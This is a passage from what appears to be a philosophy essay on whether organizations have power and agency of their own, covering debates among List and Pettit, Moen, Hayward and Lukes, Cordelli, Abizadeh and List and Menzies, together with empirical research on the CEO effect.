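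The reduction fails question by question, because nobody can work out whether a company favours closure just by asking its members whether they do. But the company's view still depends on its members. Anyone who knows all the directors' votes on p and q, and knows that they follow the premise-based procedure, can work out the board's position. List and Pettit accept this, because they hold that a group is nothing more than its members organized in a certain way. On their view, the group's judgements supervene on all the facts about individuals taken together.

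A reductionist who is allowed to combine facts about many people, as in the example of the two officers with keys, can therefore restate how the company reached its judgement. The divided company is still awkward for anyone who keeps Weber's definition of power. The plant closes over its workers' objections although nobody in the company wanted it to close, so either the company's will prevailed or nobody's did.

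### The charge that group agents are fictions

Many writers have treated talk of group agents as a useful fiction. According to Moen, Pettit replied to three versions of this idea in 2014. The first is that such talk is shorthand. The jurist John Austin used it for brevity, and the philosopher Anthony Quinton thought it plainly metaphorical. The second comes from Hobbes, who held that a company of merchants or a state is an agent only because some person or majority speaks for it. The third is that group agents are modelling devices. Scholars of international relations, for example, model countries as agents that want to cut defence spending, while assuming that officials make the decisions.

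Pettit's reply to the first two versions relies on the discursive dilemma. If "the board believes" were shorthand for what most directors believe, the board in the example would believe a contradiction. Hobbes made a similar mistake when he assumed that the voice of the greater number could serve as the voice of the whole. Against the modelling version, Pettit argues that if we can reliably interpret a group as an agent, then it is one, so calling it an agent is not a fiction. This argument will persuade only those who accept Dennett's view of agency. List himself later took the more cautious position that successful interpretation is good evidence of agency but does not guarantee it.

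Pettit's theory can also explain how Steinbeck's bank could evict families even though every man in it hated doing so. In *Five elements of group agency*, he argues that members sustain a group agent by going along with the parts it requires them to play. They must know that they are contributing, but they need not be willing, and they may have no acceptable alternative, like workers who would otherwise starve. The group's goals are those set by its authorized voice, which may be a spokesperson or a procedure that combines many members' contributions.

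The bank officer who signs eviction orders only to keep his salary was a problem for Abizadeh's account. He is not a problem for Pettit's, because he knowingly helps the bank pursue a goal that he does not share. Even if everyone in the bank is like him, Pettit can attribute the power to evict to the bank, but only if the bank's procedures produce the goal. If one hard-hearted president dictates the goal, the power may well belong to the president.

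Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how such a group could begin. On Pettit's account, people become an agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could undertake anything as a group unless they were already an agent. List and Pettit's theory suggests an answer. Each founder separately intends to set up and follow a procedure for reaching joint judgements, and the group can begin to reason once enough of them follow it.

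### Rovane's stricter standard

Rovane (2014) is also a realist about group agents, but she thinks List and Pettit start in the wrong place. They show that combining votes does not produce rational results, then look for ways to repair the voting. Rovane thinks voting goes wrong because people vote the same way for different reasons. Directors 1 and 2 both call the plant dangerous, but if one is worried about a gas leak and the other about the roof, they may disagree once somebody fixes the roof. She would start with the requirement that any rational agent deliberate and choose from a single point of view. She argues that a group can do this if its members reason together from the group's point of view instead of contributing separate opinions.

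Rovane concludes that when people deliberate in this way, some of their thoughts belong to the group's point of view, and what is left to each of them is "somewhat smaller than human size". List and Pettit hold that people remain natural persons however many groups they join, but Rovane replies that there are no natural persons. In her view, an agent exists only where someone has made the effort to achieve rational unity, and this can happen within part of a human life, across a whole one or across several.

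If Rovane is right, the reductive account faces a new difficulty, because the members of a true group agent are no longer intact agents whose separate powers could be combined. But her argument would apply to very few organizations. She says that her account is not a realistic model for most political decisions or for any very large group, and that the further a group is from fitting it, the weaker the grounds for calling it an agent. Two scientists who have worked together for decades might qualify, but a multinational company, whose departments hardly talk to each other, probably would not.

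### Directors who vote strategically

Moen accepts the arithmetic of the discursive dilemma but denies that it takes control away from the directors. His *Eliminating group agency* (2023) argues that they will often misreport their views to get the result they care about most.

Suppose the board uses the premise-based procedure, and directors 2 and 3 care most about keeping the plant open. Director 2 votes that the plant is safe, although she thinks it is dangerous, and director 3 votes that repairs are affordable, although he thinks they are not. The company records that the plant is safe and that repairs are affordable, and the plant stays open. Either director could have kept it open alone. If director 2 alone changes her vote, the finding of danger fails by two votes to one, and the policy no longer calls for closure.

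Now suppose the two directors care most about the findings they believe in, and the board uses the conclusion-based procedure. By Moen's reasoning, they will vote to close the plant because the board might otherwise have to abandon those findings.

| | Directors 2 and 3 care most about the findings | Directors 2 and 3 care most about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | Plant closes | Plant stays open |
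| Conclusion-based procedure | Plant closes | Plant stays open |

The result depends on what the directors want, and changing the procedure makes no difference. Moen concludes that people control the board's judgements and that there is no need to posit a group mind that corrects inconsistencies. The second column is more convincing because, in the first, the conclusion-based result requires director 2 to close a plant she wants open just so that it is recorded as dangerous in the minutes.

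Whoever sets the agenda has a further kind of control. If everyone votes honestly, a chair can keep the plant open by putting only the closure to a vote, or close it by putting the two findings to a vote under the premise-based procedure. Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, extends the argument based on strategic voting and agenda control to legislatures and political parties. Franz Dietrich and List proved that, under modest conditions, every non-dictatorial procedure for voting on connected questions is open to such manipulation.

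Strategic voting can also make a group's official beliefs false. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen describes a party with three members who all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose climate policies, so they vote against that claim to let the party reject the policies without contradicting itself. An observer could understand the result by looking at the members' motives, but not by assuming that the party forms its beliefs from the evidence. Moen argues that groups that behave like this fail to meet List and Pettit's own requirement that an agent's beliefs should usually fit the facts.

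List and Pettit had anticipated strategic voting and suggest designing organizations so that members benefit from voting honestly. If the members care most about the questions that the procedure settles directly, nobody gains by misreporting their views. Moen answers that the members' preferences would still determine the result. List and Pettit also suggest encouraging a culture in which colleagues admire honest votes. Moen points out that colleagues would then have to know what each member really believes and disapprove of dishonest votes even when those votes produced the result they wanted.

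Moen is right that nothing guarantees honest voting, but his argument assumes a lot about the people it describes. Director 2 must know roughly how the others will vote, care more about the closure than about the record, and be willing to call a dangerous plant safe. In the divided company, an engineer who writes a safety report may not know what the accountants will conclude, so he may not know that a false report would save the plant. Moen treats the divided group as a very special case, but large firms routinely split questions this way.

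Even when members' strategic behaviour explains how a company reached a judgement, the company still holds that judgement. Once the company has recorded that the plant is safe, its staff may insure the plant on that basis and defend the claim in court, even after both dishonest directors have retired. List and Pettit compare members to neurons, whose workings we can usually ignore when we interpret a person. Moen objects that members, unlike neurons, can act strategically. This difference makes groups less predictable than people, but some groups may still be predictable enough to be agents.

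Moen's example shows that directors 2 and 3 each have more power than the premise-based procedure suggests, since each can prevent the closure alone. If they vote honestly anyway, they leave that power unused and the company closes the plant. Moen would say that they simply acted on a preference for honesty or for correct findings. He relies on a principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. That principle favours him only if a long account of several people's preferences is simpler than a short account of what the company judged.

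### Contributions by people in roles

Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, defends a reduction that does not depend on anyone voting dishonestly. He analyses a position in an institution as a "status role", a function that a person has because others accept that she has it, and that she carries out partly by acting intentionally in the role. A chairwoman, for example, has to call the vote, whereas a banknote, which also has its function because people accept it, does not have to do anything.

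Ludwig denies that groups, strictly speaking, act at all. Every action rests on a primitive action, such as raising a hand, which an agent does directly and not by doing something else. When a company closes a plant, the directors raise their hands, a secretary types the minutes and a guard turns a key. No primitive action is left for the company to perform. On Ludwig's view, "the company closed the plant" describes how people in accepted roles each contributed to the closure, and only those people are agents.

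Defenders of corporate agency can reply that a company acts through its staff, as a client acts through a lawyer who signs a contract for him. The comparison is imperfect, because the client hired the lawyer himself, while a company needs people even to do that. List and Pettit can more safely reject the demand for primitive actions, since their definition requires only that an agent can affect its surroundings in pursuit of its goals. A reductionist will think this definition is too broad, and examples are unlikely to settle a disagreement about what "action" means.

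Ludwig's account best describes how a closure happens, because it covers everyone from the chairwoman to the guard and requires no special assumptions about their motives. It has more trouble explaining why the plant closes. In the divided company, the plant closes because it is dangerous and too expensive to repair, but no contributor believes both. Ludwig can say that the staff accepted a rule that combined the engineers' finding with the accountants'. List and Pettit would agree, and add that an organization that combines findings this way and keeps to the result over time is doing what an agent does when it reasons.

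### Organizations that fail the conditions

Even on List and Pettit's theory, many groups have no power of their own. Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate wants can be metaphorical. Reading groups, groups of friends and romantic couples usually lack power of their own too. Lewis-Martin (2022) explains in *What kinds of groups are group agents?* that their members share intentions, but whatever the group does depends directly on the members' own attitudes.

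Formal organization is not enough to give a group power of its own either. If a founder or a permanent majority faction settles every question in a firm, the firm may behave like an agent, but its power reduces to theirs. A board that acts only when everyone agrees may often have no view. A board that votes only on outcomes may be unable to give a consistent reason for its decisions, which makes the next one hard to predict.

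Lewis-Martin himself asks instead whether a group's activities produce and sustain one another, so that the group would run down if any of them stopped. Beliefs and desires are not central to this test. He points out that Apple carried on much as before after Steve Jobs died, because Jobs had only served a function within the company. This is good evidence that Apple did not depend on one man, but weaker evidence that it has power of its own, since an individualist can say that the power passed to the people who took over Jobs's work.

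Steinbeck's bank is hard to classify because the driver knows so little about it. If the local bank only passes on instructions from the East, it has no judgements of its own to keep consistent, so it fails List and Pettit's conditions. The larger institution behind it might meet them, provided its instructions come from a procedure rather than one person's wishes.

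## The case that some power has no holder

Reductionists and non-reductionists both assume that every power belongs to some person or organization. Some theorists of structural power reject this assumption because they think laws, markets and social norms can control what people do even when no one directs the result. Critics doubt that such control is power, since power-to and power-over are both capacities of agents.

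### Hayward and Lukes on housing

In their dialogue, Hayward and Lukes argue mostly about one case, the shortage of decent, affordable homes for poor and black residents of older American cities. Lukes holds that people attribute power partly to assign responsibility, and that the powerful are the agents, individual or collective, whom we can hold responsible for significant outcomes. In this sense, a landlord who turns away black tenants is powerful, and so is an official who could ease the shortage but doesn't, even if she has never noticed the problem. But to the extent that the shortage results from the uncoordinated choices of many buyers, renters and lenders, Lukes calls it structural and denies that anyone's power produced it. His condition applies equally to people and organizations, since a bank can meet it if a bank can be an agent.

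Hayward replies that this leaves out much of what matters. During the twentieth century, industry left the older cities and middle-class white families moved to the suburbs. The cities' tax revenues fell just as black families were arriving from the rural South and needed housing. Nobody coordinated the exodus, and few people would blame a family for moving to a suburb as they would blame the landlord. But governments and private investors had put money into the suburbs, and each municipality could zone its own land and spend its taxes on its own residents. People made these arrangements and could change them. Hayward therefore wants to describe social constraints on freedom as power whenever they are significant, unequal and remediable, whether or not a powerful agent is responsible for them. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) judges power relations by how much the people they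 affect can help reshape them, a test that doesn't require finding anyone to blame.

Lukes answers that reformers can criticize and change a zoning system without calling it powerful. This seems right, and it weakens Hayward's claim that Lukes's concept of power hinders reform. Lukes adds that an agent has power only when she could act otherwise, so an official with only one available course of action is powerless and merely passes on the structure's requirements.

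Lukes also worries that powerful people will use talk of structures as an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution state and local officials respond first. A Michigan sheriff, Warren Evans, sent food, water and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. The comparison shows that people in authority disagree about how tightly the rules bind them, but it doesn't prove that Rumsfeld was free to act, because a sheriff and a defense secretary face different laws.

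Hayward's best argument is that structures and powerful agents limit people in much the same way. A discriminating landlord makes it harder, though not impossible, for black tenants to find a home, and Lukes still counts him as powerful. Zoning laws also make it harder. If limiting someone's options is enough for power in the landlord's case, it is unclear why it should not be enough in the case of zoning laws.

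Hayward supports this with the history of the Federal Housing Administration, which insured close to a third of new American housing from the New Deal era to the early 1960s. Less than two percent of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. The officials who designed the programme clearly held power. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way, but the pattern of investment and the division of cities into separate municipalities still put black families at a disadvantage. Hayward thinks power still operates there. Lukes could answer that these are lasting effects of power that officials once held.

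Hayward and Lukes come closest on political responsibility, which both think people can share without being at fault. For Hayward, who takes the idea from Iris Young, this means a duty to understand the process and act together to change it. Lukes concedes that people who could help remedy a constraint they did not cause are responsible and "thus powerful". Hayward is concerned with constraints that people could remedy, alone or together, so Lukes can find a holder for the power to change almost all of them. They still disagree about whether a constraint is itself a form of power while nobody changes it.

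### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) described bureaucracy as a system of bureaus in which no one can be held responsible, and called it "rule by Nobody". She reasoned that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the worst tyranny, because nobody is left to give an account. In a passage The New York Review of Books printed in 2013, she also wrote that citizens of a full bureaucracy have no one to argue with or put pressure on.

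Arendt's definition of power makes it hard to cite her in support of power without a holder. She defined power as the human ability to act in concert, and held that it belongs to a group only as long as the group keeps together. In the bureaucracy she describes, everyone has lost the power to act, so it is a case of rule without power. It can also be hard to tell whether nobody in a bureaucracy decided or the bureaucracy conceals who did, and her description fits only the first case.

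The political theorist Chiara Cordelli makes a similar claim about markets. In *Who Controls the Future?* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, she argues that the investment process governs capitalist societies. Investment steers a society towards some futures and away from others, for example towards car-sharing companies and away from public transport, whereas gravity only limits what people can do. No agent sets the direction of investment, and even the largest institutional investor cannot determine it alone.

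Investors do not govern as a group either. Cordelli points out in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* that they compete and have no procedure for reaching joint judgements. They often copy one another, but this does not amount to coordination. Their interests also conflict, since a climate policy that hurts one investor may enrich another who owns shares in renewable energy. An investor who won't cut labour costs may not survive the competition. She concludes that "the mode of investment rules, not the investors". Such a group is not an agent on List and Pettit's theory either.

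Cordelli does not call this rule domination, because she thinks domination requires a dominating will and an injury to the victim's status. She calls the harm alienation, meaning that citizens can neither see their society's future as something they made together nor endorse it. She compares it to a trustworthy and transparent computer making a person's most important decisions well. The person would still be alienated from her own life. The comparison suggests that the harm can occur even when there is a ruler, since one could say that the computer rules. If a secret committee of investors turned out to be in charge, citizens would have just as little say in their future.

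Jaarte, in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, agrees that investors are not an agent but thinks they can still dominate people. He imagines two chemical plants on a river. Waste from one plant would not harm the fish, but waste from both would poison them. Each owner, without consulting the other, tells a fisherman that she will hold back her waste only if he pays $1,000 a month for its disposal. He has to pay one of them, though neither can make him pay her rather than the other. Jaarte calls the owners a diffuse collective, people who behave alike without acting together, and argues that the fisherman would be no better off if they were a single firm.

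The fisherman is clearly at someone's mercy, but the example doesn't show that power can lack a holder. As long as one owner is ready to dump her waste, the other alone decides whether the fish die. Each could make a difference by acting otherwise, so both meet Lukes's condition. Jaarte's main case, capital flight, is harder for Lukes. Hundreds of investors separately prepare to leave a country whose new government plans to nationalize industries, and the government gives up the plan. No single small investor could have made or withdrawn the threat. Jaarte notes that capital flight played a central part in the French government's retreat from its 1981 programme.

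### Power that works without action

Abizadeh argues that some power that seems to have no holder does have one. Elicitory power, the passive kind held by the mafia godfather in his example, depends only on whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Power exercised through action also requires that the outcome come about through the agent's intentional actions, and that her favouring it help explain why she acted.

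Abizadeh uses "structural power" to mean elicitory power that someone has because of her position in a social structure. He imagines a society where people readily notice and satisfy the wishes of anyone with light skin. A darker-skinned person buys a skin-lightening cream so that others will treat her as she wants, and it works. She has clearly exercised power. But she has only imitated, with some effort, an advantage that light-skinned people have without doing anything, so it would be odd to deny that they have power too.

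Abizadeh's account covers part of Hayward's case. Suppose suburban officials forbid apartment buildings because they know what local homeowners want. On this account, the homeowners have power over zoning even if none of them has ever asked for anything.

Abizadeh's treatment of causes covers more of it. A single family's move to the suburbs can be a partial cause of a city's financial ruin without making a difference to it, like the push of one of his three assassins, because the move belongs to many sets of departures that are just large enough to ruin the city's finances. Whether the family also exercised power depends on its attitude to the result. Abizadeh allows for power over effects that people regret, so a family that saw what was happening to the city and left anyway might have exercised power, while one that had no idea probably did not.

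Abizadeh goes further with the case of a small business owner who cannot leave the country for family reasons. Hundreds of other owners can leave, so the government keeps taxes low and he benefits. His wishes play no part in causing the policy, but Abizadeh still credits him with power because the policy varies with what owners in his position tend to want. If they all came to want better schools for their future workers, taxes would go up. This is the least convincing of his cases, because the policy would stay the same if this one owner changed his mind, and his wishes match it only because he usually agrees with people who matter more. Abizadeh himself suspects that it would be inappropriate to resent such a person, though others might fairly ask him to help prevent harm.

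Structural power and power held by agents therefore differ less than the housing dispute suggests, because a structure can give people power that they themselves hold. But Abizadeh deliberately sets aside whether structures have power themselves, and his tests identify no holder where an outcome follows nobody's preferences. This may often be the case in Cordelli's unplanned economy, since competing investors can together produce a future that none of them wanted.

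### Luck, constraint or mere cause

The main objection is that what is called power without a holder is really luck, constraint or causation. The philosopher Brian Barry, whom Lukes and Haglund quote, defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Dowding warned of the "blame fallacy" of thinking that whenever some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. A mountain range constrains travellers and a drought causes hunger, but neither has power over anyone.

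Lukes and Haglund reply that luck explains very little. Winning a lottery once is luck, but if policy suits the same group decade after decade, there must be a reason. Abizadeh offers a sharper test, which is whether the outcome would change if the person's preferences did. Someone who lives beside a clean water system that needs no maintenance benefits from it all her life. If she came to prefer kombucha, the pipes would still deliver water, so she benefits without having power, unlike the capitalist, whose taxes would change with his wishes. Both replies are good, but they work by showing that the person who benefits holds the power, so they don't support the idea of power that nobody holds.

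Neither Hayward nor Cordelli gives a strong reason to prefer the word "power" to "constraint". Hayward can distinguish structural power from mountains and droughts because the constraints she has in mind are social and remediable. But English spelling is also social and remediable, and it is probably harder on children who grow up without books, and few people would say that it has power over them. Cordelli's distinction is that investment sets ends. Investors do have ends, chiefly returns, and the direction of the economy results from their pursuing them, but it doesn't follow that the process has ends too.

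Much of this disagreement may be about words. *Agency and structure* argues that structural and agent-based accounts can describe the same world without contradiction, and that the choice between them reflects the question asked and the responsibility one wants to assign. Hayward and Lukes do accept nearly the same facts about housing. But how much any agent could have changed an outcome is a factual question, and the answer affects what one should expect of an organization.

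### An organization that nobody in it approves of

Suppose that everyone at a debt-collection firm dislikes its harsh methods, and that the firm could replace anyone there, including the directors, within a week. If the power behind those methods is structural, new staff will use them too. Persuading the staff that the methods are wrong will achieve little, because they already think so, but a change in the law or in how creditors pay for collection should change the firm's conduct fairly quickly. In *On structural power* (2018), Hayward argues that social norms work through incentives and practical habits as well as through the stories people tell to justify them. A collector who believes none of the justifications may therefore still make the calls.

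On the structural view, competing firms should also behave alike however they make decisions, whereas on the non-reductive view firms form judgements of their own, so those with different procedures should sometimes adopt different methods in the same market. A firm that could give up its harsh methods and stay in business has a choice, so by Lukes's test either the firm or someone in it has power over them. If every gentler firm has gone bankrupt, the structural description fits much better, although legislators may still have the power to change the market.

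The staff might also refuse together. Marin argues in *Structural responsibility* that people can disrupt a structure by acting in ways that don't conform to their positions in it, and that they have a responsibility to do so. Arendt likewise thought that political institutions decay once people stop upholding them. A single collector who refuses to make the calls loses her job and changes nothing, but if all the collectors refused, the calls would stop. So they hold an unused power as a group, unless the firm could replace them all as easily as one.

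## Whether an organization has effects that its members do not

At the debt-collection firm, a manager sets the targets, a supervisor hands out the accounts and a collector dials. Between them, they do everything it takes to make the debtor's phone ring. The firm can replace any of its collectors and go on making the same calls, which may suggest that the firm itself causes them. However, it is hard to see what the firm could add to what these people do.

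The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this kind of argument about minds and brains. If the state of a monkey's neurons is enough to make it reach for a piece of fruit, then its intention to reach cannot be a further cause of the movement, unless the intention simply is that state of the neurons. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, trace the argument to what Kim called the exclusion principle. According to this principle, if one property is enough to bring about an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it also causes that effect. Applied to the firm, the argument has four premises:

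1. The firm's policy of calling debtors at work supervenes on what people do and are disposed to do.
2. The policy is distinct from any particular pattern of acts and dispositions, because other people with other habits could have carried out the same policy.
3. On any given day, the acts of particular people are enough to bring about a call.
4. The exclusion principle is true.

The policy therefore does not cause the call. Power-to is a capacity to bring about outcomes, so a firm whose policies never cause anything has no power, even if it meets List and Pettit's definition of a group agent.

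The third premise is true only if the particular people include outsiders, such as the engineers who keep the telephone network running. So even if the argument succeeds, it attributes the effects to scattered people, many of whom do not belong to the firm. It may also imply that individuals, like firms, have no power. If intentions have no effects because neurons cause everything, then the director who decided on harsh methods caused nothing by deciding.

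Kim did not accept that result. As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains, he was sure that mental causes exist, so he rejected the view that mental states are distinct from the physical states they depend on. An individualist can likewise reject the second premise and say that the firm's policy is the same thing as its people acting and being disposed to act in certain ways. The policy then does cause the call. So the exclusion argument leaves open whether firms have effects. It opposes only the combined claim that a firm's policy has effects and is distinct from what people do, and most defenders of the non-reductive view want to say both.

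### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies reply that something can be enough for an effect without causing it. A man who takes a contraceptive pill has done enough to guarantee that he won't get pregnant, but the pill isn't the cause. On their account, a cause has to make a difference, which means that the effect occurs in every relevantly similar situation where the cause is present and in none where it is absent.

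This rules out descriptions of a cause that are too vague or too detailed. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more and does nothing at smaller doses, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. A dose of at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too vague, because 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too detailed, because 200 mg would also have worked.

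List and Menzies apply the test to a real experiment. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from neurons in monkeys' brains and wrote a program that predicted, with 67.5 percent accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The recordings were averages of firing rates, and many different sequences of firings give the same average. Had the neurons fired in a slightly different order, the monkey would presumably have had the same intention and reached for the same target. So the monkey's intention, rather than the exact pattern of firing, made the difference to which target it reached for.

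Now suppose the debt-collection firm has a rule that somebody must call a debtor's workplace thirty days after a missed payment. The supervisor gives each account to whoever is free. On Tuesday this is Anna, and she makes the call. If she had been busy or had refused, Ben would have made it.

| Possible cause | Is there a call if it is present? | Is there a call if it is absent? | Does it make the difference? |
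|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anna's dialling | Yes | Yes, because Ben dials | No |
| The exact sequence of acts by Anna and the supervisor | Yes | Yes, after a slightly different sequence | No |

List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. It happens when the effect would still occur if the higher-level cause were realized slightly differently, which here means a change in who carries out the rule and how.

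In other cases, a member's choice makes the difference and the organization's rule does not. If the firm's rule said only that collectors should recover debts by lawful means, most of them might send letters, and the debtor would get a call at work only because Anna prefers the telephone. The rule and the member can also both make a difference. Suppose the rule requires a call at work, Anna reliably makes such calls, and nobody else knows where the debtor works. There would be no call without the rule, and none without Anna even with the rule in force.

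List and Menzies prove that causes at the two levels can coexist exactly when the effect depends on how the higher-level cause is realized. They conclude that the exclusion principle, restated in terms of difference-making, holds in some systems and fails in others. If they are right, we need empirical evidence about how replaceable a firm's members are to determine whether the firm or its members cause an effect.

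### How much the reply establishes

Kim would probably not have accepted this test, because he thought of causation as one thing producing another. On this view, Anna produces the call and the rule does not, which is close to Ludwig's point that only people perform primitive actions. List and Menzies answer that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, from whom he took the idea, explains what production is.

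That answer is fair, but the example of Anna is awkward for them too, because it is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before a backup can, and they expressly exclude such cases from their account. Anyone who watched Anna dial would say she caused the phone to ring. Similarly, each of Abizadeh's three assassins helped to kill the victim, although any two could have done it without the third.

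The difference-making test is more convincing as a test of power. Anna caused the call, and the debtor may reasonably resent her for it, but she could not have spared him by refusing. Whether he got a call depended on whether the rule was in force. If power over an outcome means being able to affect whether it happens, Anna had very little of it, and whoever or whatever controlled the rule had a lot.

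A reductionist can accept all this and still restate the difference-maker in terms of people. "Somebody at the firm calls the debtor" meets both conditions without mentioning a rule, and so does "enough of the staff are prepared to call, and to replace anyone who isn't." Both describe individuals without specifying which ones, much like the earlier description of two officers who will each turn a key if the other does. List and Menzies show that neither Anna nor Ben holds the power over the debtor, but they don't rule out that the staff hold it.

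Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, argues that their test also accepts causes it should reject. He imagines a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. Scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box, draw one at random, and show it to the pigeon. The disc is crimson, and the pigeon pecks. Had the disc not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore passes the test, even though the exact shade still seems irrelevant to the pecking.

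The same situation can arise in a firm. Suppose a new owner nearly bought the company and would have both dismissed Anna and scrapped the rule. In that case, nobody would have called without Anna, so her dialling counts as making the difference, even though it still doesn't matter who dials. Jäger's remedy is to remove the detail but keep the more general fact. If Anna had gone and the rule had stayed, Ben would have called, so the call did not require Anna. On Jäger's version, the exclusion principle is true, but it rules out the lower-level details and leaves the higher-level causes in place. A defender of organizational causes therefore doesn't have to reject Kim's principle.

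Jäger also objects that List and Menzies leave too open which situations count as relevantly similar. They need some situations besides the actual one to count as equally close to it, since otherwise their first condition would hold automatically whenever the cause and the effect both occurred. They say the choice depends on context and discipline. This choice matters a great deal for organizations. The firm's rule makes the difference if only one collector at a time may differ, but if the whole staff may differ, including the directors, some situations contain people who would ignore the rule, and it no longer guarantees a call.

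### Individualism about what exists, holism about some explanations

In 2013 List and the political theorist Kai Spiekermann used similar reasoning to reconcile individualists and holists in political science. They accept ontological individualism, but they think that some social regularities have to be explained by referring to institutions, states or cultures. These are the robust regularities, which would persist if different individuals, or the same individuals with somewhat different attitudes, were behind them. A regularity that depends on particular people is better explained in terms of those people.

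On this view, we should study the firm's rule to learn why debtors keep getting calls at work, and the collector to learn why one debtor got an unusually cruel call. The position is attractive because it keeps the claim individualists care most about and still explains why a complete diary of Anna's week would be a poor answer to the debtor's question. It conflicts with the strict form of methodological individualism that Lukes described, but not with the milder form, since the rule works through a mechanism that anyone can trace from person to person.

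Something can explain an effect without having power. A high interest rate may robustly explain a rise in missed payments, but it has no power because it is not an agent. For the firm to have power, its rule must explain the calls well, and the firm must also be something that could have adopted a different rule for reasons of its own.

The same reasoning can show that the firm makes no difference either. Suppose that if this firm stopped calling debtors at work, its creditors would take their business to competitors that would make the same calls. The firm is then in Anna's position, since the debtor gets his call whatever it does. The market and the law determine whether he gets it, as the structural view predicts. Someone who argues that a firm has power because its staff are replaceable should therefore check whether the firm is replaceable too.

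### Counting the same power twice

If both the firm and its directors have the power to stop the calls, there may seem to be twice as much power as there really is. List and Menzies answer a similar worry about causes by contrasting their cases with a firing squad. When two soldiers shoot a prisoner, each shot is a separate cause, and one can ask whether he would have died if only one of them had fired. A rule and the particular way people carry it out are not separate in this sense, because one cannot remove everything that people do and are disposed to do and still have the rule.

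So saying that the firm stopped the calls and that the directors stopped them by voting need not be double counting, but adding the two together is. A survey that listed a bank, its board and its president as three powerful actors in a town would exaggerate the town's power, just as adding a company's assets to the value of its shares would exaggerate the town's wealth. The members' powers also do not have to sum to the organization's, as the example of the three shareholders and their trade association illustrated.

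Responsibility is similar. A court might fine the firm for its rule and a director for concealing it, because these are different wrongs, but the debtor should receive compensation for his lost job only once.

### Changing the person at the top

If power depends on what would happen with other people in place, studying organizations that replaced someone should help. Researchers have done this most often with chief executives. They usually take many years of company results and divide the variation into parts associated with the calendar year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. The "CEO effect" is the share of variation associated with individual chief executives after accounting for the other factors.

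The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of work in 1972 with a study of 167 large American companies over twenty years. They attributed about 6.5 percent of the variation in sales and 14.5 percent of the variation in profit margins to chief executives. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) note that the share attributed to chief executives varied considerably between industries. Many readers concluded from the study that leaders hardly matter. Thomas (1988) argued that this study and later ones had consistently shown the opposite, and supported the argument with data on large British retailers.

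More recent American results look similar. Quigley and Hambrick cite a 2007 study by Crossland and Hambrick that attributed 4 percent of the variation in return on assets (profit as a percentage of what a company owns) to the year, 12 percent to the industry, 19 percent to the company and 13 percent to the chief executive, leaving 52 percent unexplained. The CEO effect was far greater in the United States than in Japan, which Crossland and Hambrick attributed to cultural differences in how much freedom individuals have to act. The CEO's share therefore depends on what the people and rules around chief executives allow, and does not measure a fixed capacity of theirs.

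Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, suspected that much of the CEO effect was luck. A chief executive who serves for four years may have four good years by chance, and the standard method counts them as her effect. Fitza tested this by replacing the companies' real results with random numbers. The real data gave a CEO effect of 17.7 percent. The random data should have given none, but the effect averaged 13.3 percent over a hundred trials. Fitza concluded that only about 4 to 5 percent of the variation could clearly be attributed to chief executives.

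Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and found a CEO effect of 18.0 percent of the variation with real data and 11.0 percent with random data. The second figure is almost exactly what chance would produce. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so the model could fit 2,228 more averages than it could with companies alone. When results are pure noise, each extra average absorbs about 1/20,347 of the variation (the denominator is one less than the number of yearly results), so 2,228 of them absorb about 10.95 percent.

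A standard correction for this, adjusted R-squared, penalizes a model for every extra average it fits. With it, Quigley and Graffin found a CEO effect of 13.0 percent in the real data and zero in the random data. They preferred multilevel modelling, which treats CEOs as nested within companies and companies within industries. It gave 21.8 percent for the real data and 0.1 percent for the random data.

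This refutes the simplest version of Fitza's argument. But luck usually isn't independent from year to year, since a failed product or a rise in the oil price can affect a company for several years. Fitza argues in his 2017 rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost impossible to tell from luck whichever method one uses. The dispute therefore depends on how long a company's good or bad luck tends to last. FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* lists a 2022 study by Keller and colleagues as a successful replication of earlier work. The study again found a large CEO effect in a much larger sample, along with a larger company effect than the original.

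Another of Quigley and Graffin's results matters more for the question of who holds power. When they entered chief executives into the older kind of model before industries and companies, the CEO effect rose from 18.0 to 52.8 percent, nearly as much as the usual order assigns to industries, companies and chief executives combined. Most chief executives in such data run only one company, so their records reflect the company's usual performance as well as their own contribution. The data cannot show how to divide the performance the two share, and the usual order assigns it to the company by convention.

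### Moves, illnesses and deaths

One way around this problem is to follow managers who change companies. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar traced top managers who had worked for more than one large American company. Some borrowed more, or bought more companies, wherever they worked. Including managers' identities in the analysis explained about five more percentage points of the variation in return on assets.

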